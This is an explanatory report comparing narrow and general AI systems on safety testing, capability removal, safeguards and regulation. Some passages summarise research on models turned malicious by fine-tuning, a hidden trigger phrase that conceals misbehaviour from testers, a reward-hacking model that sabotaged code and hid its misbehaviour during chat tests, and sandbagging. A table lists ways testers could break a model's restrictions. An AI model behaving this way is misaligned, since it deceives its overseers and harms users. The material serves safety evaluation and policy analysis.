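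Biologists now have many specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins or analysing genomes. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, 2025) assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and alter them. *Biology AI Models Are Scaling Rapidly* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

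A low figure like that isn't alarming in itself, since many of the models may be harmless. But a developer can't tell from a model's stated purpose whether it is harmless, so these models need capability elicitation too.

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from many forms of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants so that the model would be poor at working with them. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* and found that further training restored some of the missing ability, though only to a limited extent. As with gpt-oss, testing only the released version would have missed this.

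Other safeguards sit outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, found that this software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. They used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work and did not make the proteins, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The safeguard also depends on every supplier using it.

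In some ways a specialised model is easier to test for misuse than a chat model. It produces one kind of output, so evaluators have fewer dangerous abilities to consider, and a genome model is unlikely to recognise that it is being tested. But evaluators can't safely make a dangerous design to confirm that it works, so they have to rely on proxies and on other models' predictions. The risk of misuse also depends heavily on the user. Most of these tools need an expert to run them and interpret the results, and a general model that could do both would lower that barrier.

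### Comparing the two records

Waymo's safety record can be stated as a rate, injury crashes per mile, because the job is defined. The same is true of the sepsis model, which missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases. For a general chat model, there is usually no total to divide by. Nobody outside the company knows how many people asked about a drug dose last month, or how many got a dangerous answer. The totals that do exist tend to come from tests such as AISI's hacking exercise, and a count from a test with the misuse filters off doesn't show how often agents misbehave in office work.

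A defined job makes it possible to measure how often a system fails, but someone still has to collect and publish the data. Hospitals used the sepsis model throughout the three years between its release and the Michigan study. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other driverless-car companies don't publish their mileage. Its researchers found 50 crashes by Cruise's vehicles and 10 by Zoox's that were serious enough to report to the police, but without mileage they couldn't tell whether either number was good or bad.

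Misuse is harder to count for both narrow and general systems. People who use a chemistry model to look for poisons don't report it, and the worst cases may be so rare that years without one are weak evidence of safety. A narrow tool has no advantage here unless its developer has tested what a malicious user could do with it.

The available figures can't show whether narrow systems are safer as a class. Waymo's cars and the original sepsis model both have clear records, but the cars' record is mostly good and the sepsis model's is poor. A general model with no comparable record might have done the sepsis model's job better or worse. Finding out would require testing both systems on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same limit on false alarms.

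## Can narrow systems replace general models, or general models be made narrow?

Few researchers have tested a specialised system and a general one on the same cases, and where they have, neither kind always performs better. The distinction is also blurred, since many "specialised" systems are general models with further training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, write that the most competent system in any particular field is now a general one. That claim fits their examples, mathematics and programming, better than it fits driving.

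A developer gives up little by choosing a narrow system that does the job as well as a general model. If no narrow system does, the developer can try to narrow a general model, either by changing the model itself or by restricting the system around it.

### Medical questions and eye photographs

In 2023 Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a version of its general model PaLM 2 with extra medical training, had correctly answered 86.5% of a set of US medical licensing questions. Later that year, Microsoft researchers used capability elicitation to get 90.2% from OpenAI's GPT-4 without giving it any extra medical training. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee et al., 2023) describes their method. For each question, the researchers put similar solved questions in the prompt and had the model reason in writing. They repeated this with the answer options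 in different orders and took the most common answer.

Exam questions suit language models because they are text, but the best specialised models have recently done better than general ones on photographs. In 2025, RETFound and a well-prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro performed nearly equally well on the Indian eye photographs. In the 2026 tests by Nouyed and colleagues, however, MedSigLIP beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on both collections. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was slightly smaller on the second collection, on which it had not been fine-tuned.

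MedSigLIP was also the least specialised of the three image models in those tests, yet it beat both the eye model and the retinal model. The way the researchers adapted each model may partly explain this, but the result does not support the idea that narrower training is always better for a narrow job.

Specialised models have a clearer advantage in running costs. RETFound has about 300 million parameters, the numbers set during training, whereas Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion. The difference in computation is smaller, because large models often use only some of their parameters for each word. A clinic could run a model of RETFound's size on its own computer instead of renting one.

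Using a general model can reduce development costs. A specialised approach requires collecting labelled examples and training a new model for each task, while a general model may need only a new prompt. The saving was smaller than this suggests in the eye study, because Ayhan and colleagues still needed a labelled collection from which to pick the examples for each prompt.

### Designing proteins

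A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, so designers of new proteins look for shapes that will stick to a chosen target. Specialised models such as RFdiffusion have designed such proteins for several years. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), the company's general models can now do so by reasoning and writing code.

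In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then worked out amino acid sequences for those shapes and selected which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%.

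This comparison is weak because the two teams didn't work on matched targets, and targets differ greatly in difficulty. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the individual targets. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, the success rate ranged from under 2% to 28%. Choosing different targets could easily have moved the average by more than the eight-point gap between GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion. The 10.9% success rate also came from general and specialised models used together, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

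A second experiment started from antibodies that already worked. OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to the target. Of 272 redesigned fragments based on five antibody drugs, 179 still bound. The higher success rates are unsurprising, since it is easier to preserve a protein's ability to bind its target than to create that ability from scratch.

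OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on a computer, using the same tasks for both.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model that customers can't use. On the same task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. When it described GPT-4b micro, its earlier model for proteins, the company warned that computer tests in this field are "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

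OpenAI's models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. They also relied on specialised tools to choose candidates for the laboratory. For now, a biologist would probably do best with a general model that can use specialised ones.

### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

A general model may outperform a specialized model on the task the latter was trained for, because hard skills often depend on easier ones that narrow training data leaves out. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to study this.

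The task can be pictured as a row of 64 switches, each on or off. A neural network receives their settings and must determine whether the number of "on" switches in a certain group of four is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which four matter. There are four such groups, with no switches in common, and the hard version of the task covers all 16 switches together.

A network learning the hard version gets almost no sign of progress, because even after identifying 15 of the 16 switches it still does no better than a coin toss. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 switches from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four easy tasks only has to combine their answers to solve the hard one.

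Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, perhaps because they could solve the easy tasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next.

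Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that driverless cars learn to drive without first training on large amounts of text. Developers can also sometimes supply the easier steps by hand. The makers of IDx-DR did something similar when they built separate detectors for different signs of eye disease and combined the results. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often it fails on real jobs.

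### Cutting one skill out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model and then keep only what the wanted task requires. *Pruning* removes pieces of the network. The developer measures how much worse the model does the task without each neuron, or small computing unit, then deletes the neurons that matter least and trains the rest a little more to repair the damage. In *distillation*, a small new model learns to reproduce the large model's outputs on the wanted task.

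Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping only its ability to read even digits. Pruning reached the required 97% accuracy with smaller networks and fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. They found the same pattern, more tentatively, when they narrowed Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to predicting Python code.

These results concern efficiency. Arguing that a narrowed model is safer also requires showing that the unwanted skills are gone, and the evidence for that is less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues took networks that had learned two unrelated versions of the switch task and pruned them as much as they could while keeping one version. After a little retraining, the networks often partly recovered the other. How much they recovered depended on the random numbers used to start training, so a developer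 couldn't have predicted it from the method alone.

They got a better result by adding a penalty before pruning. Normally, training minimises a model's error $L$ on the task. Here it minimised

$$L + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains the weights $\theta_i$ attached to one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to shrink all of a neuron's weights to nothing, instead of shrinking every neuron a little. The wanted skill therefore moved into fewer neurons. After this treatment, the researchers couldn't bring back the unwanted skill, however much or little of the network they pruned.

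Nobody knows whether this would work on a large language model. In the Llama experiment, after some repair training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model had no separate "Python" region to keep. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what else the pruned Llama could do, so they didn't show that the smaller model was narrow.

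They end by asking whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or closer to a single method that it applies to everything. A developer should in principle be able to extract one skill from a collection, but if the model relies on a single method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

### Leaving a subject out of training

A developer worried about one danger can remove only the knowledge related to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents from the training data to try to make language models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal.

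Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, a program kept any document with fewer than two listed terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the main training data passed this check. A small language model then estimated whether each remaining document contained the unwanted knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. For a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

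O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the options were never shown side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

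The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Those earlier safeguards include *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some knowledge. One method, circuit-breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when the model reads text about the unwanted subject. It did about as well as filtering in ordinary tests but was much easier to undo. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles soon weakened it. O'Brien and colleagues think training a finished model tends to hide knowledge without removing it, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

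They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good training text is scarcer than computing power. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering might therefore stop an amateur but is less likely to stop a government laboratory, which already has the data.

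Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Adding circuit-breaking made this harder, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. This may reduce safety only modestly, because a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model. A capable model might still explain the paper or connect it with others, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

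Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. When other researchers filtered out rude and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A model can learn to be rude without any particular document, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few enough documents that a developer can remove them all.

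### What filtering did to Kimi's hacking skill

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the model's weights, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

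| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

There are two likely reasons why filtering did less here than in biology. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a large amount of further training, so any filtering of that training would not have removed what K3 already knew. Second, hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. A developer can leave out documents about a virus without making a model worse at tax law, but a good programming assistant has to be able to find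 mistakes in code, and hacking relies on the same skill.

The 81% is also a lower bound on what the published model could do, because an attacker can download it and train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. No published test shows how much of the missing ability would return. The attacker might not need to retrain it, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

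### Fine-tuning doesn't make a model narrow

The usual way to specialise a general model is to fine-tune it on examples of one job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argued that such a model is still general, because it keeps the broad representation it started with. The experiments on unlearning support their argument, since brief further training could restore what earlier training had suppressed. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves in situations unrelated to the job.

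In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight such questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly out of line with human values. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

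When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model answered the other questions normally, so flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The model trained on the original requests seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would quietly give a customer dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

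In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the same effect without programming data, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that also appeared when the models read the words of morally dubious characters. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. A developer who notices the problem can undo most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

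Misbehavior may be harder to notice when it appears only in some settings. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model went on to sabotage code and cooperate with people who had harmful aims. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

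In each of these experiments, either the training examples or the rewarded behaviour was bad, and models trained on secure code stayed normal. The results do not show that a hospital would make a model broadly harmful by fine-tuning it on accurate eye grades. But real training sets contain mistakes, and a developer may not know that some of the medical advice in one is careless. A trial confined to the intended job would miss the effect on the model's other behaviour.

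### Restricting what surrounds the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use ordinary software to restrict who uses it, what they may ask, which tools it can operate and what it may send back.

Limiting a general model's output can be a very effective way to narrow it. Suppose a company uses a chat model to grade eye photographs, and a conventional program shows the patient only "refer" or "screen again in 12 months". The model may be able to explain how to attack a computer network, but that explanation can't reach the patient. The product then has as few possible outputs as IDx-DR, and testers can assess it in much the same way. They still have to measure how often the verdicts are wrong, because limiting the output doesn't make them more accurate.

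This works for grading photographs because the answer is short. An assistant that explains drug interactions to pharmacists has to write sentences, and a programming assistant has to write programs and often run them. For these products, developers usually rely on filters, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

A filter doesn't reduce what the underlying model can do. When the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous questions about biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model was highly capable on every relevant test and set new records on three of the four tests of knowledge. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra, also tested without the safeguards that customers get, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning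 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI placed it in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. Anyone who sells Astra as an office assistant therefore depends on the safeguards to prevent users from accessing that skill.

Filters make mistakes, and attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

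$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can improve these odds by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. It can also vary the restrictions by user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use biology and connecting it to a database on the subject only when a trusted scientist is using it. This would make use of filtered models' ability to draw on text supplied to them, which is otherwise a weakness.

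All of these outer restrictions fail if somebody steals the model or its developer publishes it. For an open model, only changes to the model itself can help, and researchers have been able to undo those at least partly wherever they have tried hard enough.

### Testing whether the restriction holds

Developers who narrow a general model have to show that the restrictions prevent it from doing something dangerous, rather than that it couldn't do so under any conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly distinguishes claims about a system's constraints from claims about its capabilities.

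A few normal requests won't test such a claim. Someone has to try to get past the restriction with the skill and persistence of a real attacker, which is capability elicitation with a smaller target. For the hospital's drug assistant, the work might look like this:

| Restriction | How a tester could try to break it |
| --- | --- |
| It answers questions only about listed drugs | Disguise other requests as questions about a listed drug |
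| It can read patient records but not change them | Give it a reason to change one, along with every tool it will have in the hospital |
| A filter blocks dangerous chemistry | Measure the model's ability with the filter off, then try to reach that ability with the filter on |
| Its developer left a subject out of training | Put papers on the subject in the prompt, and fine-tune the model on more of them |
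| The hospital fine-tuned it to answer in a certain way | Ask about unrelated subjects, and let it work as an agent |

Refusals can also mislead these testers. In another comparison, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some biology tests. On the questions they did answer, they scored higher than the newer model SecureBio was assessing. Those questions may have been easier, but counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have greatly understated the two models' knowledge of biology.

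How much elicitation a developer needs depends on what enforces the restriction. If the hospital's record system gives the assistant read-only access, engineers can check that permission as they would for any other program. They then mainly need to test whether the model could find a flaw in the record system, which is a real possibility for a model with Astra's hacking skill. If the assistant avoids changing records only because it was trained to, the developer has to show that no prompt, tool or further training would make it change them.

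## What does the law ask of each kind of system?

Whether a developer has to show any of this to a regulator depends on which laws apply. Most of the EU's AI Act, like American medical device law, applies to a system based on its maker's stated use. Newer rules for advanced AI apply to a model based on its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of how people use it. The two kinds of rule work poorly together when someone uses a general model for a purpose its developer never listed.

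### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose covers "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider, usually the developer, states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

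This statement largely decides whether a system is high-risk. AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt and must document their decision.

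The provider of a high-risk system must do much of what safety engineers already do. It must identify the risks of the intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", design them out where it can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chose in advance to suit the system's purpose. The IDx-DR trial, with its agreed pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, is close to what the Act describes, although the Act doesn't set any pass marks itself.

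Boine and Rolnick (2023) argue in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that this design was out of date from the start. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers added rules for general models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They were writing about a draft, but the final Act still has separate rules for systems and models.

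### Duties on the model

Under the final Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The provider has further duties if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

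The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how to do this. It is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Providers that sign the safety chapter agree to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

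### The Code's standard for elicitation

Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques have to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code gives familiar examples, including more test-time compute, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. At a minimum, the elicitation must:

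- match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario the company is assessing; and
- match the way the company expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools, based on planned products and on existing products that use similar models.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", which means the methods providers generally accept as best. A company therefore can't meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do.

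This standard is demanding on paper, and the requirement to match likely attackers resembles Redwood's human-bounding elicitation. But the Code doesn't specify how many tokens to allow or how large a safety margin to add, so two companies could reach different results and both say they had complied. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The Code is more specific about evaluators' working conditions. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower its scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. METR had ten for Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that evaluators can get much less time than the Code describes as appropriate, but it doesn't prove a breach, since the figure is only an example and other evaluations may have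 taken longer. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they search early and can't find anyone qualified.

The public sees little of the result. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the Code's standard. One entry credits a developer with using flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting success over five attempts in some weapons tests. This kind of comparison can show which techniques a company mentions, but not how well it used them.

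### What is in force in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The EU postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

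The new high-risk dates below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date of the new ban comes from *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
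| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None (added in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can therefore already demand access to a general model, while the seller of a hiring program has another year before it must meet the Act's testing rules. The product rules come later even though testing a product against a specification is the more mature of the two methods, and engineers have decades of experience with it. These rules were delayed because the standards for applying that experience to AI were not ready. Other EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, apply in the meantime.

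As Osborne Clarke's text shows, the new ban covers systems meant to produce such images, but also any system for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it intended the program for other uses. It has to find out what users could get the program to produce, which is a limited form of capability elicitation.

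### American medical devices

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has exempted it. The FDA can infer this intention from the label, advertising and other evidence. IDx-DR is a device, but a general chat model doesn't become one merely because people ask it about their symptoms.

A maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who often want to retrain their systems. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker describes each change, explains how it will develop the change and what tests it must pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make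 those changes without another application, provided that the device keeps its intended use. For instance, the maker of a program that detects retinopathy might agree with the FDA on the sensitivity the program must reach before it can be used with a new camera.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification". Neither arrangement helps much if a product depends on another company's chat model, which may change without notice.

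Open-ended output causes a further problem, because a program can do something more dangerous than its stated use without anyone changing it. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting, in November 2024. In a background paper for that meeting, the agency gave the example of a program that summarises a patient's visit but invents a diagnosis nobody had discussed. Testing before release can find some of these errors but can't cover every possible answer, so the meeting also dealt with monitoring after release.

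The committee returned to the subject in November 2025, when it discussed chat programs for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any generative device for that purpose. The committee considered a hypothetical therapy program for adults with depression, first on prescription and then with less medical supervision. It still followed the intended-use approach, asking what evidence a particular product would need for particular patients rather than trying to assess chat models in general. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA.

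### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

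A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for elicitation. A company could use a weak method and still comply, as long as it described the method honestly and followed it. The EU's Code has stricter requirements for the tests, but companies can choose not to sign it.

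New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

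Wang and colleagues use the New York bill as an example of confused drafting. The bill defined AI as something that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which fits a loan-scoring program, but its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative models.

### A chat model in the emergency department

Suppose a European hospital connects a general chat model to its emergency department's records. The model reads the nurses' notes and ranks patients by urgency. Its developer describes it as an assistant for writing, research and programming, and never mentions triage.

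The developer has to document the model and, if it is powerful enough, assess its systemic risks. None of this would show whether the model recognises a heart attack in a patient who complains of back pain. The chat product isn't classed as high-risk, because triage isn't its intended purpose. The developer could easily foresee that some hospital would use it for triage, but the Act's duty to analyse foreseeable misuse applies only to systems already classed as high-risk.

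The hospital has now given the system a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 of the Act makes anyone who does that the provider. So the hospital has to analyse the hazards, set the limits and run the tests. It might decide that the model must mark fewer than one in 200 patients who need immediate care as non-urgent. By the $3/n$ rule, to show this the hospital would have to test the model on about 600 such patients without a miss. It could start by testing on old records, where it knows what happened to each patient, before risking a live trial.

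As the system's user, the hospital also has to assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell patients about it. A public hospital must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights.

The original developer would normally have to give the hospital technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it has "clearly specified", perhaps in one sentence of its terms of service, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on information and access, but a developer that has ruled out medical uses has little reason to sign. The hospital could then be responsible for a model that it can't examine.

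Article 25 works even less well if nurses paste their notes into a chat window without asking anyone. The hospital may not realise that it has a triage system, let alone that it might legally be the system's provider.

Software for triage will often also be a medical device under EU law, though hospitals that make devices for their own patients can qualify for a conditional exemption. When a high-risk system falls under both laws, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the device law, according to the European Parliament and Council.

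In the United States, what the law requires depends largely on who turns the model into a triage tool. A company that sold it as one would be making a medical device. Congress exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its advice. The FDA has doubted that they can do so when a decision is urgent, as it often is in triage. If the hospital sets up the tool itself, nobody has sold anything with a medical claim. The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, and its authority over tools that hospitals build for themselves is unclear, though patients could still sue.

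| What someone needs to show | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't give serious help to a weapon-maker, or safeguards prevent it | The developer, under the systemic-risk rules | A large developer publishes its own assessment, under SB 53 |
| The model ranks patients safely | The hospital, once the high-risk duties begin | A company that sells it for triage; possibly nobody if the hospital sets it up |
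| Nurses can catch its mistakes | The hospital | The hospital, mainly through ordinary medical liability |
| The model's known weaknesses | The developer, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses | SB 53 requires a list of intended uses, but not this |

SB 53 would at least let an American hospital see that triage wasn't among the model's intended uses. But it wouldn't require the developer to look into triage errors, because a patient's death after too long a wait doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe, even if the same error happens in many hospitals.

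### Regulating the use or the model

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally write rules about what AI does and its effects, rather than how it works. A rule about triage would then cover both a narrow program and a chat model. They argue that technical thresholds cover the wrong systems. A threshold for training computation might miss a program that spreads misinformation but was trained with little computation, yet cover a harmless climate model. It also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less computation.

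Companies can also design around such rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules for crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random and may be no safer.

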